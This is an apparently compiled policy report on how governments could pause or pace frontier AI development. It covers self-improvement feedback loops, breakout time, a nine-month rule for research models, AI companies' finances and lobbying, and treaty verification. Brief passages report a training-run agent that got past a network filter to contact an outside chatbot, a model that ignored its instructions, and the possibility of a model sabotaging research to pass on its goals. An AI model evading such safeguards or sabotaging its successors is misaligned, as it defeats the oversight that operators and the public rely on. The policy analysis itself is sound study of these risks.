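Output figures can mislead in the same way. According to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic reported about 4 times for its own staff. All of these gains are self-reported.

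OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled person would need a few days to finish, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

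OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that use is rising fast, but without the starting share it doesn't show how much research depends on AI coding. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and developers have since released stronger models. By contrast, Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that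 wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

Even good tests of research skill don't measure everything governments need to know. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current evaluations measure components of the feedback loop, but not how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of later AI development. Companies hold most of the data that could settle this, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this data, since existing rules either do not properly cover internal AI research or do not specify what to measure.

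### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more training compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research does not guarantee it, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI systems become better at finding them. They express the condition as a product:

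r × a × b > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The term a is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%, and b is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues derive their measure of capability from Epoch AI's index.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have been tripling each year. Epoch AI's data imply that b is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if a exceeds 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch AI's index must make research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that this gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

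At 9%, the product is about 0.6. An initial improvement of 1% then leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still more than double the effect of human research, which matters seriously for a government that relies on a fixed compute ceiling.

The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining also depends heavily on r. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. These would lower the threshold from 15% to between 8% and 13%, and the estimated 9% would already exceed the low end of that range. But research inputs may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year, since companies now use far more compute for AI labour. That would make r smaller and the threshold higher.

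The need to run experiments could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow along with frontier models. A need for large experiments would also make restraint easier, because authorities that controlled the large clusters would control the experiments too. They would still miss discoveries that need only a few chips, and Barnett's study of past improvements suggests that these are common.

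Chan and colleagues calculate that if such obstacles did not matter and r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator of a pause would need to get from the permitted level of AI capability to a dangerous one. Nuclear negotiators used the same idea in the 2015 agreement with Iran, which they designed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. AI differs in that a more capable model can speed up work on the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. A pause that begins at a higher level of capability therefore leaves a violator with less progress to make and better tools for making it.

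Suppose that danger is some number of equal steps away, and that a well-equipped violator without AI help needs 12 months for each step. The table compares this with cases in which the first step, taken when danger is four steps away, also takes 12 months, but better models make each later step shorter.

| Pause begins | No AI speed-up | Each step takes two-thirds as long as the last | Each step takes half as long as the last |
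|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps below danger | 48 months | 29 months | 22.5 months |
| 3 steps below | 36 months | 17 months | 10.5 months |
| 2 steps below | 24 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 step below | 12 months | 4 months | 1.5 months |

If inspectors need nine months to find a secret project and governments need another three to stop it, the breakout time must be at least 12 months. If AI didn't help with the research, governments could pause one step below danger. If each step takes half as long as the last, they would have to pause four steps below.

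The result depends on how quickly a violator can move. Training runs can take three months or more, so AI help may not be able to shorten a step below that. With a minimum of three months per step, the last column becomes 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and a pause three steps below danger would be just early enough. A violator with fewer chips would also be slower. At a third of the speed, every figure in the original table triples, though the shortest is still only 4.5 months. A violator that had only an open model six months behind the frontier would start about half a step lower, which would lengthen a nine-month breakout in the middle column to about 13 months.

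Officials may have even less time if they misjudge where danger begins. If they think they have stopped three steps below danger but are only two below it, they lose a third of their time in the first column and more than half in the last. Nobody can currently measure these steps, so a government that wanted a reliable margin would have to stop earlier than its best estimate suggests.

Once a pause has begun, governments have few good ways to lengthen the breakout time. MIRI's draft would let the governing council limit chip production so that no state could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement. Scrapping existing chips and dismantling the supply chain that makes them would do much more, since a violator might then need a decade or longer to build the infrastructure it needed. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be worthwhile. Deleting the most capable models would also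 help, but no state could prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

All this favours pausing early, because waiting makes a pause harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project describes one reason to wait, that more capable models could help people solve safety problems during the pause. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to begin now.

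Legislation is slow by comparison. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for large developers, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The whole reported rise in Claude's share of research, from under 1% to 26%, happened between those dates. Governments can act much faster under existing emergency powers, as the export-control order of June 2026 showed, but only if those powers cover what they need to stop. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures and activate them as evidence arrives.

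### The nine-month rule

A government could also let AI research continue but keep the newest models out of it. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing models to conduct or assist AI research only if they finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still sell newer models to customers for other work, so the public would usually see a model before anyone used it to build its successors. The rule would also delay any attempt by a model capable of sabotaging research to give the next model its own goals.

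The rule has a stronger effect when progress is fast. If models gain 10 points on Epoch AI's index in nine months and each point adds 9% to research productivity, researchers using the older model would be about 42% as productive as with the newest one (1/1.09¹⁰). If models gain 20 points in that time, the figure falls to 18%. In the AI Futures Project's own modelling, the rule likewise would allow faster progress at low capability levels than minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, but slow it more at high ones. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have less reason to object to the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

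The rule would be hard to enforce because auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to repair a general software library that the training team also uses, or to summarise a paper on a relevant branch of mathematics. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgements with practice. Ideally, the Project would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if companies used them to get around the rule.

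Regulators would also have to define when a model is finished, because developers keep adjusting models after release. If small updates did not restart the nine-month period, a company could use a series of them to turn an old model into a new one. If every update restarted the period, companies might put off fixing faults in the models their researchers relied on.

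## Economic dependence and the influence of AI companies

A government could have all the legal powers and technical tools it needs to restrain AI development and still decide that using them would be too damaging. Each year more people rely on AI systems, and investors put more money into developing better ones. Some of that money goes into politics. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but the influence of AI companies as reversible.

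Restraining frontier development would affect users and investors differently. A hospital that uses a current model to write up patients' notes can carry on as before if nobody trains a better one, provided the current model stays available. Someone who bought shares because they expected much better models could lose heavily even if every existing model kept running. How much users would lose therefore depends largely on whether a regime permits inference.

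### People who already rely on AI

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. At that pace, the share would reach half in nearly five years. It is a crude measure of dependence, because a firm that occasionally consults a chatbot counts the same as one that could not operate without AI.

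Spending has grown much faster. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). But customers may depend less on any one supplier than this growth suggests. Anthropic warned investors that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could leave, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

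Governments and armed forces use the same companies' models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but he gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Losing all of its suppliers at once would presumably be much harder than replacing one over six months.

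All these users would keep the models they have if governments halted only training, but not if they limited inference. Preventing dangerous models from being built is therefore also less disruptive than restricting their use later.

Some people would object to restraints on frontier AI development even if they lost nothing they already had, because they hope later models will cure diseases or take over dangerous work. Barnett notes that companies can promote such benefits before any have appeared. He also expects job losses and malicious use to turn some people against further development.

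### Money that depends on better models

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to the Financial Times' count after first-quarter results. Much of it is for data centres. These could still run existing models if training were halted, but it is hard to tell how much of the spending assumes that models will improve.

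More is known about Anthropic's spending, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Serving customers was profitable. It cost about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, and partner fees and marketing cost another 19 cents.

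Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing power than it now uses. In a confidential draft of its prospectus, which Reuters saw in September 2026, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over about a decade. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of this spending or would owe it regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carried the Reuters report.

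By the time Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, it had signed more deals and enlarged others. Tom's Hardware puts the total at between $782 billion and $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that the higher total combines fixed minimums with spending that may never happen, so it is not a firm debt. The table shows the five deals with the largest stated amounts. The yearly figures spread each sum evenly over its term, except the figure for SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which uses the full monthly rate.

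| Partner | Total | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | $32 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | $11 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
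| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

The five deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the partners had delivered everything. Suppose governments then banned training, and Anthropic used all this capacity to serve customers. Partner fees and marketing take 19% of revenue, so Anthropic would need revenue of 103/0.81 ≈ $127 billion a year to cover the deals. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Anthropic would have to nearly double that using only the models it already had. If it cancelled the SpaceXAI deal, it would need about $81 billion a year, a fifth more than its third-quarter rate.

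Judging by these sums, which leave out salaries and the smaller deals, a company like Anthropic could survive a ban on training as long as customers keep buying more of its existing models. They might do so, since Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. A worldwide halt would also keep rivals from winning its customers with better models, but if only the United States halted training, foreign developers could catch up and take the business.

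Anthropic would still be financially vulnerable because its computing costs are largely fixed, while most customers pay based on usage. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and more likely to default. Companies could reduce this risk by negotiating future contracts that let them withdraw if governments restrict training. Without such terms, each new commitment gives a developer, and the suppliers expecting its payments, another reason to oppose restraint.

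### How the losses would reach savers

Until 2026, the direct owners of the leading AI start-ups were mostly venture funds, sovereign wealth funds, large technology companies and employees. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock-market debut. By the close, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That is about 19 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so shareholders clearly expect much more growth.

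Many people will own some of these shares without choosing to. Index funds, which hold much of the world's retirement savings, generally have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track. FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their rules in 2026 to admit large new companies sooner. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* reports an estimate that such funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports another estimate, that they could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

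Savers' direct stake in Anthropic is still small. Thirty percent of the shares it sold were worth about $29 billion at the first day's close, so index funds would together lose about $14 billion if the price halved. Savers have much more at stake in Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have long been among the largest companies in the main indexes. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing, so they could lose both a customer and an investment if there were a halt.

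A stock market listing probably matters more for politics than for Anthropic's own decisions. According to thezvi, the founders hold a special share that largely keeps them in control, so new shareholders cannot easily force the company to go faster. But if a president ordered a halt to frontier AI development, the share price could fall the same day, and millions of people would see the effect in their pension statements. If OpenAI lists in 2027, as investors expect, more savings will be exposed to such a fall.

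The cost of a halt could also fall before any government acts. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing and a 6.4% drop in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion. If investors stop expecting rapid progress, a halt will destroy less wealth, although a government facing a slump may be less willing to risk making it worse. A state rescue of AI companies would also give taxpayers a stake in them. Progressives in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution opposing such a rescue in October.

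### What campaign money achieved in 2026

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain personally from building it. Direct lobbying costs them little. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. The industry's campaign spending is much larger, but it has gone to both sides.

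Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections), supports light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that the network's committee Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

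Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. Its higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that its money changed any results.

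The contested races were less encouraging for the industry. Leading the Future spent $8 million and helped to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a normally safe state for her party, and she lost. The campaign against Bores also drew objections from many OpenAI employees and led Brockman to withdraw a further $25 million donation.

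Both networks then largely avoided close contests. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), they spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to shape candidates' views on AI and plans to spend again in 2028.

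Candidates do not always do what their donors hope. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting him. But the industry needs far fewer reliable allies to block a law than its critics need to pass one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. This advantage matters more for a restriction that has to last for years than for one imposed in the first weeks of an emergency, when a president can use existing powers.

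### What voters want

Public opinion has moved against the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many data centres, used voters' unease about them to defeat a sitting governor and a sitting senator.

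It is less clear that these voters want to restrain frontier models. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. That question combines concern about AI with local disputes over electricity bills and land. HR NEWS reported just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes.

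Polls find support for slower AI development. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found the same year that 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe. Neither question mentioned the economic cost of restraint, and people might answer differently if a halt had just reduced the value of their pensions.

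### AI systems as persuaders

AI companies could also try to change people's minds with their own products. Barnett mentions one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive these systems are. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

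The AI systems moved people by about 14 points more than the control conversation. They beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had picked the topics, had three weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes for doing well. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

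The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could produce. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while human debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion tended to rise with the number of checkable claims, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were bad at telling which were false.

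Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If one voter in ten had a single conversation like these about restraint, average support across all voters would shift by about 1.3 points at first, and the shift would shrink to about 0.2 points several months later. The initial shift could decide a close vote held the same week. Blocking restraint for years would take repeated conversations, and the experiments do not show how their effects would add up.

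A company that runs a popular chatbot is unusually well placed to have those conversations, since people already use the chatbot every week. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the company can also decide which positions its model will argue for. Supporters of restraint could use the same technology, but they would mostly depend on the companies they want to restrict, or on open models.

### Companies that ask for restraint

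Many people in the AI industry want it to slow down. The July 2026 letter asking for pacing tools came from employees of the frontier companies. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

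David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI should "go ahead" and slow down. In the post, which Townhall (2026) reprints, he argued that the two companies were the frontier and didn't need anyone's permission. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law or require regulatory approval of models. He argued that lawsuits over harmful products and customers' dislike of unpredictable models already gave both companies a commercial reason to be careful. If they did not slow down, he wrote, people would know that they had really wanted regulation that favoured them.

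Sacks is right that nothing stops a company from slowing its own work, but its rivals can continue. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments, and customers without long contracts could move to OpenAI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competition when the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes him telling TIME in February that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On thezvi's reading, Anthropic likewise treats pacing in its prospectus as something the whole industry must do. The company released a new model, Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay.

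If the two companies agreed to slow down together by holding back better products, they would be restricting competition, so they would probably first want the antitrust protection that the president can approve under the Defense Production Act. Sacks's description of a two-company frontier also leaves out Google, which has an enormous stock of chips. The best open models are only months behind, so a long pause could let other developers catch up.

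His point about commercial motives is stronger for some dangers than for others. A company has good reason to fix a model that breaks into other firms' servers, because it may be sued and lose customers. It has much less reason to give up a model that is profitable and reliable but brings a dangerous successor closer, since the harm would come later and fall mostly on other people.

### What the companies' own pauses show

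OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

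OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

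These episodes show that a large developer can interrupt frontier training at short notice and stay in business. The Paypers reported that in October OpenAI was telling investors its growth had accelerated. A government-ordered pause of a few weeks would therefore probably do limited economic damage, particularly if customers could keep using existing models.

These pauses are much weaker evidence that a government could impose a long halt. The companies chose what to stop and when to start again, and their managers expected to resume. Outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for what had stopped, which a rival state would not accept. No one had to overcome a company that wanted to continue and had the support of its lawyers, suppliers and shareholders.

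The pauses did give the companies practice in stopping their own training runs safely. Officials could ask every frontier developer to write down and rehearse a procedure for this, with little burden on anyone.

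## Rival states, verification and enforcement

A company that could safely stop training will still object if its foreign competitors carry on, and its government may take its side. Restraint in one country therefore lasts only as long as that country can tolerate falling behind. For it to last longer, rivals have to agree to it, check each other's compliance and punish cheating. Barnett classes weak enforcement and states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible failures, but he thinks geopolitical changes would be difficult to reverse.

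### How long one country can hold back alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

Other measurements support the raw lead. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Testers in 2026 found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months. The best of these models are mostly Chinese, so those lags are also rough estimates of the national gap. The estimates may be too low, partly because American companies have better models they have not released. But Chinese companies may also be holding models back, which would make the gap smaller.

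The estimate of a year is much less certain, because nobody has seen how fast Chinese developers would advance without new American work to copy. The estimate implies that they would slow down considerably. If they progressed at a fraction s of their usual pace, closing a lead of L months would take L/s months.

| Raw lead | Full pace | Two-thirds pace | Half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
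| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |

A government could also slow its companies without stopping them. Suppose the lead is six months and American companies work at half speed. Chinese developers might manage three-quarters of their usual pace, because they would still have some new American work to copy. The gap would then close by a quarter of a month each month and disappear after 24 months. American companies would have made 12 months' progress in that time, a delay of one year. The delay is the same as for a full halt in the table when Chinese developers work at half pace. A government could therefore impose about a year of delay before the lead disappears, either all at once or spread out.

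The United States could speed up again before the budget ran out, which the AI Futures Project recommends if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. The group also argues that racing may not preserve the lead, because China might steal a very capable model soon after it was finished. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters. This is plausible, but only if companies use the time to improve their security.

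China might also choose to slow down once the United States had done so. Even then, Scher and colleagues expect the leading developer in the rest of the world to catch up in a couple of years unless its government joined the slowdown. They think the two powers could persuade almost every other state to join by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or by imposing sanctions if necessary.

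### Showing that nothing is hidden

In a joint regime, each government has to convince the other that it has no secret chips or research programmes. Military bases are harder to open to inspectors than declared data centres, because an inspector looking for chips might also learn about codes or weapons. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that a state is cheating.

Such disputes can last for years, as one over Iran's Parchin complex did. In early 2012 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit a building there that it suspected Iran had used for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons. Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite images showed work that could have removed evidence. In September 2015 Iranian technicians collected samples themselves under the agency's monitoring. A state could move chips out of a building in far less time.

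The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution called managed access. An inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address their concerns in other ways. This may suit AI well, since inspectors could measure a base's electricity use and heat without entering its most secret rooms. They could rule out the presence of 100,000 H100s, but a thousand could easily go unnoticed among the base's other machinery.

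A large secret programme can run for years before an insider exposes it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it involved tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but no detailed account from inside until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The case suggests that whistleblowers are a weak safeguard by themselves in an authoritarian state. It does not show that inspectors would have failed, because the convention provided for no inspections.

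Governments also need a reason to accept inspection. Choussat and Khoja argue that the United States and China have one because rogue AI agents, terrorism and mass unemployment would hurt both countries wherever the systems came from. But their rivalry also gives them reasons to refuse. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, Beijing would see a freeze as a way to make the American lead permanent, while Washington would worry about giving that lead away.

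### What START inspectors could see

Choussat and Khoja take nuclear inspections as their model. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) shows what rivals can agree to and how long it can take. Talks began in June 1982. The Soviet delegation walked out at the end of 1983 over new American missiles in Europe, and negotiations resumed in 1985. The two sides signed the treaty in July 1991, and it took effect in December 1994, more than twelve years after talks began.

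New START, the successor to START I, took about a year to negotiate and was signed in April 2010. The negotiators could reuse much of the earlier treaty, and both countries had officials with years of experience in inspections. A small AI agreement, such as trial inspections of one data centre in each country, could give later negotiators similar advantages, which is a good reason to begin with one even if it restrains nobody.

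New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and inspectors could not count them.

Under START I, American monitors lived near a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it. This method would work well for AI, because inspectors could record new chips as they left a handful of factories. Counting warheads is a less useful model, because inspectors could not tell from the number of chips what the chips were doing.

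Inspectors also lost access when relations broke down. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, which expired in February 2026. Each side could still watch the other's missile silos by satellite. A similar breakdown over AI would weaken verification more, because satellites can show a data centre but not whether it is training a forbidden model.

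### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

START bound two countries that already had huge arsenals. An AI agreement would also have to discourage newcomers, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, aims to do for nuclear weapons. The NPT recognised five nuclear-armed states. The other members promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate disarmament.

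The writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, objects that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty, and attributes most of the restraint to American power. It argues that allies held back because they believed the United States would defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and the same uncertainty is leading South Korea and Japan to reconsider going without nuclear weapons.

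The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record looks better on closer inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. North Korea is the only country that joined and later built nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

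American power and the treaty also reinforced each other. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes, and the treaty supported that pressure with a common standard and inspectors. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but the Free Beacon is probably right that states give up a powerful weapon more readily when they feel safe without it. An AI agreement would therefore need to offer protection as well as rules, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

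More worryingly, an AI agreement may have less room for failure than the NPT. Nuclear deterrence has so far held with nine armed states. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single violator could cause a catastrophe, so their regime would need a better record than the NPT's.

The Free Beacon also thinks a treaty comes too late because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, and no sensible leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while under attack. This is a strong argument against withdrawing existing models, but a much weaker one against a ceiling on new training, which would let every country keep the tools it has.

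### Penalties, sabotage and force

A state that considers cheating will weigh what it could gain against the chance and cost of getting caught. Suppose undetected cheating would bring a gain of G, detection would bring a loss of C, and inspectors have a probability p of detecting it in time. Cheating does not pay if

pC > (1 − p)G

To deter a violation, the loss from being caught has to exceed nine times the gain from going undetected if the chance of detection is 10%, but only a ninth of that gain if the chance is 90%. Better inspection can therefore deter violations as much as harsher punishment does, and it is less likely to start a war.

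The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would rely on export controls, sanctions and visa bans. These could work well against a country that imports its chips, but they may not be enough against a major power whose leaders expect advanced AI to give them a decisive military advantage. The draft therefore also provides for disrupting the violator's development if other measures fail.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival achieve unilateral dominance, and that this threat should deter all of them from trying. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured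 destruction.

Their proposed responses escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks on training runs, then to open attacks on power supplies, and finally to physical strikes on data centres. To keep the threat credible and limit the damage, they suggest that states make clear what would provoke each step and build large data centres far from cities. MAIM does not require states to sign a treaty. Choussat and Khoja likewise see sabotage and export controls as a fallback if either country refused inspections.

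Critics doubt that states would know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that deterring superintelligence has an observability problem, because a government may mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid whose main advance is a better algorithm. AI progress also has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch, so rivals may disagree about whether anyone has crossed a line. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, examined the conditions for deterrence the same year and concluded that the deterrence proposal would need changes to meet them.

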